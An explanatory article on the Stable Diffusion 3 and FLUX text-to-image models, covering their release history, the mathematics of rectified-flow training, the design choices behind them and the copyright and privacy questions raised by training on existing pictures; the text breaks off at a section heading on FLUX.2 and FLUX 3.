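# Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX: rectified-flow training, copyright and privacy

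## What are Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX?

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are two families of text-to-image models, which generate a new picture from a written description called a prompt. Stability AI, a British company, described the method behind Stable Diffusion 3 in March 2024 and released the first model in the series for download that June. Former Stability AI researchers founded Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, in Freiburg, Germany, the same year. Models of this kind learn from very large collections of existing pictures, many of them under copyright and many showing real people.

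### The parts of a text-to-image model

What looks like one program is several neural networks in a row.

The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes a latent eight times smaller than the picture along each side, with 16 numbers at every position where a pixel has three (red, green and blue). A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels therefore shrinks from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000, a twelfth as many. This compression loses some detail, which limits the quality of any picture the whole model can make. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), FLUX.1 also has 16 numbers per position,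 and Black Forest Labs trained its autoencoder from scratch.

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. Developers usually take an existing encoder and freeze it, so it does not change while the rest of the model is trained. FLUX.1 has two text encoders, CLIP from OpenAI and T5 from Google. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked this out from the public code because Black Forest Labs had published no full technical description. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text, so pictures influenced even the part of the model that handles words.

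The main network makes the picture, working only on latents, not pixels. Given a noisy latent and the encoded prompt, it predicts how to change the latent so it looks less like noise and more like a picture that fits the prompt. In both families this network is a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots.

All of these networks consist of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. People measure a model's size by how many parameters it has. The largest model in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper has 8 billion in its main network. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports 5.6 billion for the main network of a small recent model, stored in an 11.2-gigabyte file at two bytes per parameter. The file contains no pictures that anyone can open and view, so researchers have to measure whether its numbers hold enough information to rebuild some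 of the training pictures.

In diffusion, a program trains the network by adding random noise to a picture from the collection, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to leave nothing recognisable, and having the network estimate the noise. The program then adjusts the weights to make the next estimate slightly better, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate what to remove, removes part of it, and repeats these steps until a clean picture is left. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a closely related procedure, rectified flow, in which the network learns the direction and speed of travel along a straight line between noise and picture. Many people, including Greenberg, still call the result a diffusion model.

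To produce a picture from the request "a red bicycle in the snow", the text encoder first converts the words into numbers. The program then draws a latent of pure random noise, and a different draw will give a different bicycle. The main network refines that latent step by step, and the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Most of the computation goes into the refinement, which Batifol and colleagues say usually takes 50 to 250 runs of the network for one picture. Developers reduce this computation by distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first in fewer steps or at a smaller size. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes a distilled version that needs four steps.

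### Open weights and services

A developer can let the public use a model in two ways. It can run the model on its own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts and receive pictures. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) advertises both, from "fully managed" services to weights that developers run themselves.

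When a company runs a model as a service, it sees every prompt and can refuse it, check every picture before delivery, and quickly change or withdraw the model. Outsiders see only the output. Once the weights are public, the company cannot recall the copies. Users can run the model on their own machines without the company's filters, even if the licence forbids it. Researchers can feed the model any picture and record how well it predicts at each noise level, which several tests for traces of training pictures require.

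Users can also train a downloaded model further on their own pictures. The makers encourage this, and Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* praises that model as capable of "absorbing nuanced details from small datasets". If an output looks like a living illustrator's work, the resemblance may therefore come from a user's later training rather than from anything Stability AI did, and anyone who finds such an output has to establish exactly which model produced it.

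Outsiders can download the full weights of some FLUX models but can't tell which pictures were used to train them. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers disclose, lists the weights of the largest public FLUX.2 model as available to download but found no list of data sources and no training code. Greenberg similarly reports that the code for FLUX.1 shows how the model runs, but that the dataset and training settings remain undisclosed.

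The public model is often related to the one that paying customers use, but not identical to it. Black Forest Labs made FLUX.1 [dev], which it published, by distilling FLUX.1 [pro], which it did not publish. Research on FLUX.1 [dev] therefore provides only indirect evidence about FLUX.1 [pro], since distillation could weaken or strengthen whatever the researchers measured.

### Who built them, and what they released

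The two model families share most of their authors. According to GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency, Robin Rombach and the later co-founders of Black Forest Labs developed latent diffusion at LMU Munich with Professor Björn Ommer. This technique runs diffusion on compressed pictures, and it led to the first Stable Diffusion models. Rombach then joined Stability AI and brought some of the team with him.

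The March 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 has 17 authors, all at Stability AI, with Patrick Esser listed first and Rombach last. The Decoder reported that the team left the company that spring. VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs, led by Rombach, Esser and Andreas Blattmann, announced its launch on August 1 with $31 million from investors. Fourteen of the 17 are also listed on the June 2025 FLUX.1 Kontext paper.

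Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have such similar designs because people who worked on the first brought their knowledge to the company that made the second. Nothing public shows that the two models used the same training images or filters, so the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, though much more detailed than what is published about FLUX, can't reliably fill those gaps.

The main releases, with the public availability of each, are these:

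- June 12, 2024: Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 2 billion parameters; the date is from SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases SD3 Medium, its ‘most advanced’ text-to-image generating AI model* (2024). Public weights. Two other versions, SD3 Large and SD3 Ultra, were open to users only through Stability AI's own services.
- August 1, 2024: FLUX.1, with 12 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs (2024) published the weights of FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 [schnell] and offered FLUX.1 [pro] as a service.
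- October 22, 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion) and its faster distilled version, Large Turbo. The 2.5-billion-parameter Medium followed on October 29, as The Decoder's *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with lower VRAM requirements* (2024) records. Public weights for all three.
- May 29, 2025: FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits existing pictures as well as making new ones. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025) offered the [pro] and [max] versions as services. The weights of a [dev] version went first to a private test group and then to the public, with Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*.
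- November 25, 2025: FLUX.2. Public weights for FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters; [pro] and [flex] as services.
- January 15, 2026: FLUX.2 [klein], in sizes of 4 and 9 billion. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* announces public weights for every version, and the University of Florida's *FLUX.2 [klein]* page supplies the date.
- July 23, 2026: FLUX 3, a single model that learns from images, video and sound together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) opened it to early-access users only. The image version is now an online service, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* invites companies to ask about commercial weights.
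- October 15, 2026: FLUX 3 Image Klein, the 5.6-billion-parameter model mentioned above. Public weights.
- December 3, 2026: FLUX 3.1 Image, a service. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) also offers companies a licence to FLUX weights, which is a private arrangement and not a public release.

When Stability AI released the 3.5 series, four months after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it admitted that the earlier model "didn't fully meet our standards". This time it also published the model it then called the most powerful in the Stable Diffusion family. Black Forest Labs has offered the top model of each generation only as a service and published smaller or derived ones. Models described as "open" come under a range of licences, some of which rule out commercial use.

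### Four questions in one dispute

Training on other people's pictures raises at least four separate issues, though people who argue about these models tend to treat them as one. Resolving any one of them does not settle the others. Suppose a photographer posts a wedding picture online and a developer collects it.

Copyright is an author's exclusive right, for a limited time and with exceptions, to copy an original work and make it available to others. The developer has to download the wedding picture to train on it, and probably copies it more than once. Esser and colleagues ran their entire dataset through the autoencoder and text encoders once before training, which saved a lot of computing because the main network could learn from ready-made latents. As a result, a compressed version of each picture existed alongside the original file, and a court could ask about either. These copies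 exist even if the finished model never produces an image like it.

How much of the picture the weights retain is a separate and partly empirical question. Training on it may have only slightly adjusted how the model generates white dresses and confetti in general, or the weights may have kept something specific to that photograph, which is what memorisation means here. If they did, lawyers can argue that the weights themselves are a copy, and that everyone who downloads an open model receives one. Deleting the whole training collection afterwards does not refute that argument.

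A model could retain traces of the wedding picture that no ordinary prompt reveals, or it could return a near-duplicate to a user who typed a plain description. To guard against the second possibility, Esser and colleagues removed near-identical pictures from their training data, a step they labelled "Regurgitation". However, a resemblance does not prove that the model learned from the picture. FLUX.1 Kontext and its successors accept pictures as input, so a user can upload the wedding photograph and ask for the same scene in the rain. The output will look very much like the original whether or not the original was in the training set.

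The copyright in the picture normally belongs to the photographer, not to the couple in it. But the picture is very likely the couple's personal data, which in EU and UK law means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If the photographer sold the developer a licence, that would settle the copyright side of the training, but the couple could still ask on what legal basis the developer processes their faces. People who appear in no training pictures can also be affected, because a user can upload a single photograph of someone and try to make an intimate image of them without their consent. Batifol and colleagues say they trained FLUX.1 Kontext to resist making such images.

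## How does rectified-flow training teach a model to make pictures?

Suppose the training program has reached the photographer's wedding picture. The picture's latent has about 262,000 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A latent full of random noise is another point in the same space. The program draws a straight line between the two, and the network has to predict the velocity that would carry a point from one end of the line to the other in one unit of time.

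Three groups published this idea within weeks of each other in 2022. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) used a straight line between noise and data and gave rectified flow its name. *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) allowed any smooth curve. The term flow matching comes from *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022). All three papers put noise at t = 0 and the picture at t = 1. Esser and colleagues reversed this for Stable Diffusion 3, so their velocities have the opposite sign.

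### One training step

With the picture at t = 0 and noise at t = 1, the program does the following:

1. Take the latent of a training picture, x₀, and its caption.
2. Draw noise ε: one random number for each number in the latent, from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Choose a timestep t between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues chose it evenly, while Esser and colleagues favoured the middle of the range.
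4. Mix the two: z = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.
5. Give the network z, t and the encoded caption, and have it output a velocity v.
6. Compare v with the true velocity of the line, ε − x₀, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

Over many pictures, noise samples and timesteps, the network therefore minimises

loss = average of ‖v(z, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²

where the double bars mean "square the difference for every number in the latent and add up". Batifol and colleagues give the same formula for FLUX.1 Kontext, with one extra input for the picture that the user wants to edit.

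For example, let the picture be a single number, x₀ = 2, and let the noise be ε = −1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is z = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the target velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. The target is negative because the velocity points from the picture towards the noise, which is the smaller number here. It is −3 at every t because the mixture moves along a straight line at constant speed.

Each time the wedding picture comes round again, the program pairs it with fresh noise. No noise sample belongs to any picture in particular.

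### From noise back to a picture

To generate, the program follows the velocities backwards. In mathematical terms it solves the equation dz/dt = v(z, t) from t = 1 to t = 0. A computer cannot do this continuously, so it takes short straight steps, a method that goes back to Leonhard Euler in the 18th century. With a step of length h, the rule is

new z = z − h × v(z, t)

and t falls by h. In the example, a network that has learned its one picture outputs −3 at the starting point −1. A single full step gives −1 − 1 × (−3) = 2, which is exactly the picture.

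Most text-to-image samplers adjust the learned velocity using a technique called guidance. They run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference. The network must therefore also learn to work without a prompt. In their comparison of training methods, Esser and colleagues blanked each of the three text encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%, which leaves about one training step in ten with no text. They generated images using 5 to 50 Euler steps.

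If one step is enough in the example, why would anyone need 50?

### Why the paths bend

If we add a second training picture at −2, as common as the first, lines to different pictures can cross. The line from noise −1 to picture 2 passes through z = −0.4 at t = 0.8 with velocity −3, and the line from noise 0 to picture −2 passes through the same point with velocity +2. The network receives only z and t (and a caption, which may fit both pictures), so it has to output one velocity for both lines.

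The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the two lines' velocities, weighted by how likely each line is. Noise near 0 is more common than noise near −1, so the second line gets 62% of the weight and the first gets 38%. The best prediction is 0.378 × (−3) + 0.622 × 2, or about 0.11, which matches neither line's velocity.

At t = 1 the noise is unrelated to the picture the program paired it with, so the best guess for the picture is the mean of the two training pictures, 2 and −2, which is 0. Starting from −1, the velocity is then −1 − 0 = −1. A single full step therefore lands on 0, which is a blend of the two pictures rather than a copy of either. Liu and colleagues show the same result in a two-dimensional example, where one Euler step produces the mean of the data.

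Taking more steps fixes this error, because the network can correct the direction at each step. Starting from −1, two steps end at −1.93 and four end at −2.00. The exact path moves from −1 to about −0.9 before turning back and going to −2, so it is curved even though every line in the training was straight.

It also ends at the "wrong" picture. Training paired the noise −1 with the picture 2 as often as with −2, yet the finished model always carries −1 to −2. Two paths that follow the same velocity field can never cross, because at a shared place and time they would have the same velocity and continue together. Where training lines cross, Liu and colleagues explain, the flow "rewires" them: paths that would have crossed turn away from each other and swap destinations. (A perfect average over two pictures can end only at one of the two, whereas a real network approximates the average and can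 make something new.)

The literature on these models uses the phrase "straight paths" loosely. The training lines are straight by construction, but *A Survey on Pre-Trained Diffusion Model Distillations* (2025) warns that training on independently drawn noise and pictures may not give straight paths in generation. Lipman and colleagues likewise stress that an optimal path for each picture does not make the overall flow optimal.

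Esser and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. If the paths were perfectly straight, the number of steps would make no difference. When they cut the steps from 50 to 5, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell by 4.3% in a smaller model and by 2.7% in their largest. With 20 steps, it fell by at most about a quarter of a percent. They attribute the larger model's advantage partly to a better fit to the straight-path objective. This can't be the full explanation, since even a perfect fit leaves some bends, but in practice the paths are straight enough for a few dozen steps to work.

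### Why single pairs are enough

What a developer really wants is the average velocity at every position and time, taken over all pictures and all noise. Call it u(z, t). The obvious loss would compare the network with u directly:

direct loss = average of ‖v(z, t) − u(z, t)‖²

Nobody can compute u for a large collection of pictures, because at every z the program must weigh all the pictures that could have led there. An older approach avoided computing u by solving the whole equation from noise to data during training, but Esser and colleagues say this takes too much computation for large networks.

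Lipman and colleagues proved that the program can ignore u and train on one pair at a time. The argument takes only a few lines of school algebra. Expand the square in each loss:

direct: ‖v‖² − 2 v·u + ‖u‖²

single pair: ‖v‖² − 2 v·(ε − x₀) + ‖ε − x₀‖²

The first terms are the same. The last terms do not contain the network's weights, so they don't affect training. In the middle term, v depends only on z and t, so averaging over all the pairs that pass through z replaces ε − x₀ with its average at that point, which is u by definition. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient on average and the same optimum. This result is known as conditional flow matching.

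Following the average velocity produces the right pictures. Imagine a crowd of points, each moving along its own training line. The number that enter and leave any small region in the next instant depends only on the average velocity there. If every point moves at the local average velocity instead, individual points take different routes, but at every moment the crowd has the same distribution as it would on the training lines. It therefore starts as noise and ends with the distribution of the training pictures. In the two-picture example, noise below zero ends at −2 and noise above zero ends at 2, so half the points reach each picture, as in the training set.

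Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden point out that the loss generally stays above zero even at the optimum, so its value alone doesn't show how close the network is to that optimum. This follows from the constant between the two losses. At the crossing point above, for example, the real velocities are −3 and +2, so even the perfect answer of 0.11 has an average squared error of about 5.9.

How much one picture contributes to the average velocity depends on the noise level t. Many pictures contribute when there is a lot of noise, but nearly all of the average may come from one picture when there is little. For example, at z = 1.25 and t = 0.25, the picture at −2 could be the source only if the noise had been 11, which a standard bell curve practically never produces, so the average there is almost exactly the velocity of a single picture.

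Real networks only approximate u. The error can be checked at t = 0, where the input is a clean picture and the noise could have been anything. Noise averages to zero, so the exact velocity is −x₀. *Improving Rectified Flow with Boundary Conditions* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used FLUX's own decoder to turn the velocity that FLUX.1 [dev] predicts at t = 0 into an image, and found that it clearly departed from the theory. The paper shows example images for FLUX but doesn't measure the gap. FLUX.1 [dev] is also a distilled model, so part of the error may come from the distillation.

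### How it relates to diffusion

In ordinary diffusion the network usually estimates the noise, which sounds like a different task. On a straight line it's the same task in other units. Rearranging z = (1 − t)x₀ + tε gives

ε − x₀ = (ε − z)/(1 − t) = (z − x₀)/t

A network's prediction of the noise, the picture or the velocity also determines the other two, except at the ends of the line, where the formulas divide by zero. In the first example, with z = 1.25 and t = 0.25, a noise prediction of −1 gives a velocity of (−1 − 1.25)/0.75 = −3, and a picture prediction of 2 gives the same velocity, (1.25 − 2)/0.25 = −3.

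Substituting the noise version into the loss gives

‖v − (ε − x₀)‖² = ‖noise guess − ε‖² / (1 − t)²

This is the familiar noise-prediction loss with a weight that depends on t. The weight is 1.8 at t = 0.25 and 100 at t = 0.9, so the same mistake about the noise costs far more when the input is nearly all noise. (Esser and colleagues list the weight of rectified flow as t/(1 − t). They use a standard form of the loss that has the rate of change of the signal-to-noise ratio as a separate factor, and the product of the two is again 1/(1 − t)².)

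Rectified flow therefore differs from earlier diffusion in the path from picture to noise, the weight of each timestep and the quantity the network outputs. The original Stable Diffusion mixed picture and noise in proportions whose squares add up to one, so the path between a single picture and its noise is a curve. A common schedule of this type uses a cosine and a sine as the proportions. It would put the example at 1.47 instead of 1.25 at t = 0.25, and the velocity would keep changing along the path.

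*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the two methods as "two equivalent formulations" that can be transformed into one another. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) finds that the various prediction targets optimise the same underlying objective and differ only in how they weight the timesteps. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) specifies that the equivalence requires noise drawn from a bell curve, which both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use.

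The equivalence applies to the ideal solution, but a finite network with limited training can still do better with one version than with another. Lipman and colleagues kept a diffusion path, changed only the loss, and found training more stable. Liu and colleagues objected to the paths themselves, because common diffusion schedules make little change near the noise end and most of it in the half nearer the picture, which makes large steps inaccurate.

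Rectified flow is closely related to diffusion, so in disputes over copyright and privacy, the name alone is not evidence that a model retains more or less of its training pictures than a diffusion model does.

### Reflow

Since the bends come from crossing lines, one remedy is to choose pairs whose lines cross less. Liu and colleagues proposed doing this with a second round of training, called reflow. Reflow draws many noise samples, runs the trained model on each from t = 1 to t = 0, and pairs each sample with the picture that comes out. It then trains a new network on these pairs with the same loss as before.

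In the two-picture example, the first model carries all noise below zero to −2 and all noise above zero to 2. Lines between these new pairs never cross, so the new network can learn a velocity of exactly 1 for the starting point −1. One step then gives −1 − 1 = −2, with no blending of the two pictures.

Liu and colleagues measure how bent the paths are by the average squared difference between the velocity along a path and the overall move from its start to its end. This measure is zero for a straight path at constant speed. They prove that in at least one of the first K rounds of training, it is no greater than the average squared distance between the original noise and data points, divided by K. But they advise against many rounds, because each round learns from the imperfect output of the one before.

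In *InstaFlow*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older diffusion model. They generated noise-picture pairs from a large set of captions, retrained the model on them for 50,000 training steps, and then distilled the result into a model that makes a picture in a single step. They judged the pictures by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The table gives their first results on 5,000 captions.

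| Model | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 25 | 22.8 |
| After reflow | 25 | 22.1 |
| After reflow | 1 | 68.3 |
| Distilled without reflow | 1 | 40.9 |
| Distilled after reflow | 1 | 31.0 |

One round of reflow evidently did not make the paths straight enough for a single step, since the score of 68.3 is much worse than that of plain distillation. Reflow was useful as preparation for distillation because it gave the distilled model an easier mapping to imitate. With longer training, the one-step model reached 23.3, close to the original model's score, and took about a tenth of the time per picture.

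Later papers are more critical of reflow. *ProReflow* (2025) notes that with a few steps, reflow lagged behind the best alternatives. In *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models*, Reu, Dromigny and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in which one round does not produce straight pairings. They also built a case where every training line passes through the same midpoint at t = 0.5. In theory, the network should average the lines' directions there and change which noise leads to which picture. In practice, training almost never draws exactly t = 0.5, the Euler steps skip it, and the model reproduces the pairs it was given. They call this memorisation, meaning that the model retains which noise goes with which picture, which is a narrower question than whether it retains a photographer's work.

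Stable Diffusion 3 shares the name rectified flow with this procedure, but its base training pairs each picture with independent noise instead of using reflow. Esser and colleagues mention reflow only as other people's work. Batifol and colleagues describe the same straight-line objective for FLUX.1 Kontext. For the [pro] version, they followed it with adversarial distillation, which produces a faster model by training it against a second network that learns to detect its output.

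## What did Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add, and did it work?

In early 2024, the evidence for rectified flow came mostly from small and medium-sized experiments, usually with models that take a category such as "dog" instead of a sentence. Esser and colleagues wanted to know whether rectified flow would also beat ordinary diffusion in a large text-to-image model. They compared 61 training methods and used the best one to build Stable Diffusion 3.

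### The 61-way comparison

All 61 versions had the same network and the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). They differed in the path from picture to noise, the quantity the network predicts, and timestep sampling, which sets how often training uses each value of t. Forty used the straight path of rectified flow. Four followed standard diffusion recipes, including that of the original Stable Diffusion, and 17 were variants of EDM, a 2022 diffusion method with adjustable noise levels.

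Of the 40 rectified-flow versions, 39 sampled some timesteps more often than others. Esser and colleagues suspected that uniform sampling trains the network too often at the ends of the line, where it only has to predict the average noise (at t = 0) or the average training picture (at t = 1). In the middle, the network has to predict the original picture from a latent that is partly noise.

The winning rule was logit-normal sampling, in which the density of timesteps is

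p(t) = 1/(s√(2π)) × 1/(t(1 − t)) × exp(−(ln(t/(1 − t)) − m)² / (2s²))

To choose a timestep t, the program draws a number u from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then sets t = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A positive m shifts training towards noisier inputs and a negative m towards cleaner ones, while s sets the spread. With m = 0 and s = 1, about 73% of training steps fall between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, compared with 50% under even sampling. Only 1.4% fall below t = 0.1, instead of 10%. Training on a timestep twice as often has the same average effect as counting its errors twice, so this sampling rule also weights the loss.

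Esser and colleagues trained each version on ImageNet, with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the category, and on CC12M, a large set of captioned pictures from the web. They scored the output by FID and by how well the pictures matched their prompts, using six sampler settings and two copies of the weights (the latest ones and a running average). This gave 24 combinations of dataset, sampler setting and weights. Within each combination, every version that no rival beat on both scores shared first place. They then removed those versions and ranked the rest in the same way to assign second place, third place and so on. The table shows some of the average places, where lower is better.

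| Training method | All settings | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow, logit-normal (m = 0, s = 1) | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Rectified flow, logit-normal (m = 0.5, s = 0.6) | 2.71 | 8.50 | 1.00 |
| Original Stable Diffusion recipe | 2.88 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| Best EDM variant | 5.63 | 13.25 | 3.25 |
| Rectified flow, even sampling | 5.67 | 6.50 | 5.75 |

Rectified flow beat the older recipe only when training concentrated on the middle timesteps. When training sampled all timesteps equally, it did much worse than the older recipe, even when generating images in five steps, where straight paths should help most.

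The winner's lead was also smaller than the ranks suggest. At 25 steps on CC12M, the winner had an FID of 89.9, against 90.3 for the older recipe and 94.9 for evenly sampled rectified flow. Each score came from only 1,000 generated images, so a gap of 0.4 could be noise. The lead was clearer on ImageNet, at 45.8 against 48.4.

The experiment also tested rectified flow with 39 timestep rules but the original Stable Diffusion recipe with only its usual one, so it doesn't show whether that recipe would have caught up with the same tuning. It does show that methods which are equivalent on paper can perform quite differently in practice. An EDM variant came out at 13.04 and evenly sampled rectified flow at 5.67, although both weighted the noise levels in exactly the same way.

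### The rest of the Stable Diffusion 3 recipe

The new network, MM-DiT (multimodal diffusion transformer), cuts the latent into squares of two by two positions, which gives 4,096 squares for a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture. Each square becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. The text encoders turn the prompt into another 154 tokens.

In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token computes how relevant every other token is to it and takes in a mix of their information, weighted by relevance. Earlier Stable Diffusion models gave the network a fixed representation of the text, which it used to form the picture but did not update. MM-DiT puts text and picture tokens into one sequence for attention, so information flows both ways. Outside attention, the two kinds of token go through separate sets of weights, since words and patches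 of a picture are very different. Esser and colleagues compare this to two transformers joined only in the attention step.

In training runs on CC12M, MM-DiT outperformed three existing designs on loss, FID and prompt match. One of the three was a transformer that joined text and image tokens and used the same weights for both. Adding a third set of weights to MM-DiT, so that tokens from the two kinds of text encoder had separate weights, brought only a small further gain, so the final design omits it.

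They also widened the latent. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder kept four numbers per position. Going from four to 16 roughly halved the squared error between a picture and its reconstruction, and lowered the FID of the reconstructions from 2.41 to 1.06. A wider latent is harder to learn, and small models did worse with it, but the disadvantage against an eight-number latent had all but disappeared in a network 22 layers deep. (A more faithful decoder also means that if a model did reproduce a training latent, the resulting picture would be a closer copy.)

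Web captions tend to name the main subject but leave out the background, the composition and any lettering. Esser and colleagues used CogVLM, a model that describes pictures, to write new captions, and trained on half original and half synthetic ones. They kept the originals because the model might otherwise lose the ability to draw things that CogVLM doesn't recognise. They compared two smaller models, one trained on the original captions and one on the mixture, using GenEval, an automatic check of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The mixture raised the overall score from 43.3% to 49.8% and the score for placing objects correctly relative to each other from 6.5% to 18%, but the score for simple colours fell slightly.

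The last change concerns resolution. Suppose every pixel of a picture has the same value c. At timestep t each noisy pixel is (1 − t)c plus noise of size t, so averaging n pixels recovers c with an uncertainty of

t/(1 − t) × 1/√n

Doubling the width and height quadruples n and halves the uncertainty. The same t therefore hides less of a large picture than of a small one. To keep the uncertainty equal when moving from n pixels to m pixels, training has to replace t with

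t' = αt/(1 + (α − 1)t), where α = √(m/n)

For a move from 256 by 256 to 1024 by 1024 pixels, the shift α would be 4. That value assumes a picture of one flat colour, which real pictures are not, so Esser and colleagues showed people samples made with different shifts. The raters strongly preferred values above 1.5 but had much weaker preferences among the higher values. The team chose α = 3 for training and generation at 1024 by 1024, which moves t = 0.25 to t = 0.5 and t = 0.5 to t = 0.75.

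FLUX.1 Kontext uses the same idea in another form. Batifol and colleagues show that the shift adds ln α to ln(t/(1 − t)), so it amounts to logit-normal sampling with a larger m. For α = 3, m is about 1.1. Half the training steps then lie above t = 0.75 and only 1.4% below t = 0.25. A privacy test that measures prediction errors on lightly noised pictures therefore uses noise levels that this stage of training rarely sampled.

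### Results at 8 billion parameters

After filtering the data and removing near-duplicates, Esser and colleagues trained models of several sizes for 500,000 steps, with 4,096 small pictures per step. The loss on pictures outside the training set fell smoothly as models grew and trained for longer, and showed no sign of levelling off. It also closely tracked GenEval scores and human ratings. This helps developers because measuring the loss takes much less work than collecting human ratings.

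The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model scored 0.74 on GenEval, against 0.67 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3, then the best published result. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the training method, because the model had also gone through preference tuning, a later stage that uses people's choices between pairs of pictures. Before that stage, and at half the resolution along each side, it scored 0.68, nearly the same as DALL-E 3. Even the tuned model was worse than DALL-E 3 at positioning objects (0.33 against 0.43), though much better at counting them (0.72 against 0.47).

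Stability AI first released a model with about 2 billion parameters. A network of that size scored 0.62 before tuning, so the public initially got a model well short of the headline result.

The larger models still had an advantage at ten steps, where the prompt-match score fell by 0.86% for the smallest of three models and by 0.14% for the largest. The largest model's paths from noise to picture were about 3% shorter than the smallest's, which suggests they were slightly straighter.

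The T5 text encoder has 4.7 billion parameters, but raters found images made without it just as attractive and nearly as faithful to the prompt. The main loss was in text inside the images, where the version without T5 won only 38% of comparisons.

### How FLUX.1 differs

FLUX.1 keeps Stable Diffusion 3's straight-line objective and 16-channel latent but uses its own autoencoder. In a test that Batifol and colleagues ran on 4,096 ImageNet images, this autoencoder reconstructed pictures more accurately than Stable Diffusion 3's.

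The main network begins with double-stream blocks, which, like MM-DiT, use separate weights for text and picture tokens but joint attention. Single-stream blocks follow, using the same weights for both kinds of token. The model then discards the text tokens and decodes the rest. Hugging Face's *Welcome FLUX.2* reports that FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks, while FLUX.2 has 8 and 48. The double-stream share of all parameters fell from about 54% to 24%. FLUX.2 thus relies more on shared weights, although separate weights did well in the 2024 comparison. No published experiment on FLUX shows how much this change helped.

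Black Forest Labs has put more visible effort into distillation, in two forms. Guidance distillation removes the need to run the network twice per step. Ordinary guidance combines the two runs as

guided velocity = v(no prompt) + g × (v(prompt) − v(no prompt))

where g is the guidance strength. If the network predicts −1 without the prompt and −3 with it, then g = 2 gives −5. In guidance distillation, a second network learns to output −5 in a single run. Greenberg found the guidance strength among the inputs of the FLUX.1 network, next to the timestep and a summary of the prompt. Batifol and colleagues used guidance distillation to make the public [dev] version of FLUX.1 Kontext. At most settings, the output of such a model deliberately departs from the average velocity that flow matching teaches, and anyone who uses its prediction errors to look for training pictures has to allow for that.

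Step distillation reduces the number of steps a model needs to make a picture. FLUX 3 Image Klein, the small open model from October 2026, comes in a base version that takes 50 steps and a distilled one that takes 16. In NVIDIA's timings on its GB300 processor, which Black Forest Labs published, the base version took 1.7 seconds per picture and the distilled one took 0.55 seconds.

Distillation speeds up generation but can introduce visible flaws, as Batifol and colleagues acknowledge. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* page advertises the undistilled model as having "higher output diversity". Less variety between outputs could also make repeated material more noticeable, although the page refers to variety in general, not copying.

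### Editing from a reference picture

When a user gives FLUX.1 Kontext a reference picture, the encoder turns it into tokens, and the program appends them to the tokens of the new picture. Each token has height and width coordinates and a third number that distinguishes the new picture (0) from the reference (1). Attention lets the network use any part of the reference when generating the new picture.

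In the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, Stability AI's researchers had tried image editing by stacking the reference latent on the noisy one, position by position, instead of appending its tokens. Batifol and colleagues also tested stacking and found that it worked worse than appending in early experiments. Appending also allows the two images to have different sizes.

They took a finished FLUX.1 text-to-image model and trained it further on millions of examples, each containing a reference picture, an instruction and the desired result.

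Black Forest Labs collected 1,026 editing tasks based on 108 pictures and had people compare FLUX.1 Kontext with its competitors. The [max] and [pro] versions came first for local changes, editing text and keeping a character recognisable. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 was better at changing a whole scene, and Runway's Gen-4 was better at imitating a style. FLUX.1 Kontext also came out ahead when a face-recognition program compared people before and after an edit. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the paper also reports failures. A slightly reworded instruction made a woman look like someone else, and one picture had visible flaws after six edits in a row.

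### What is documented for FLUX.2 and FLUX 3

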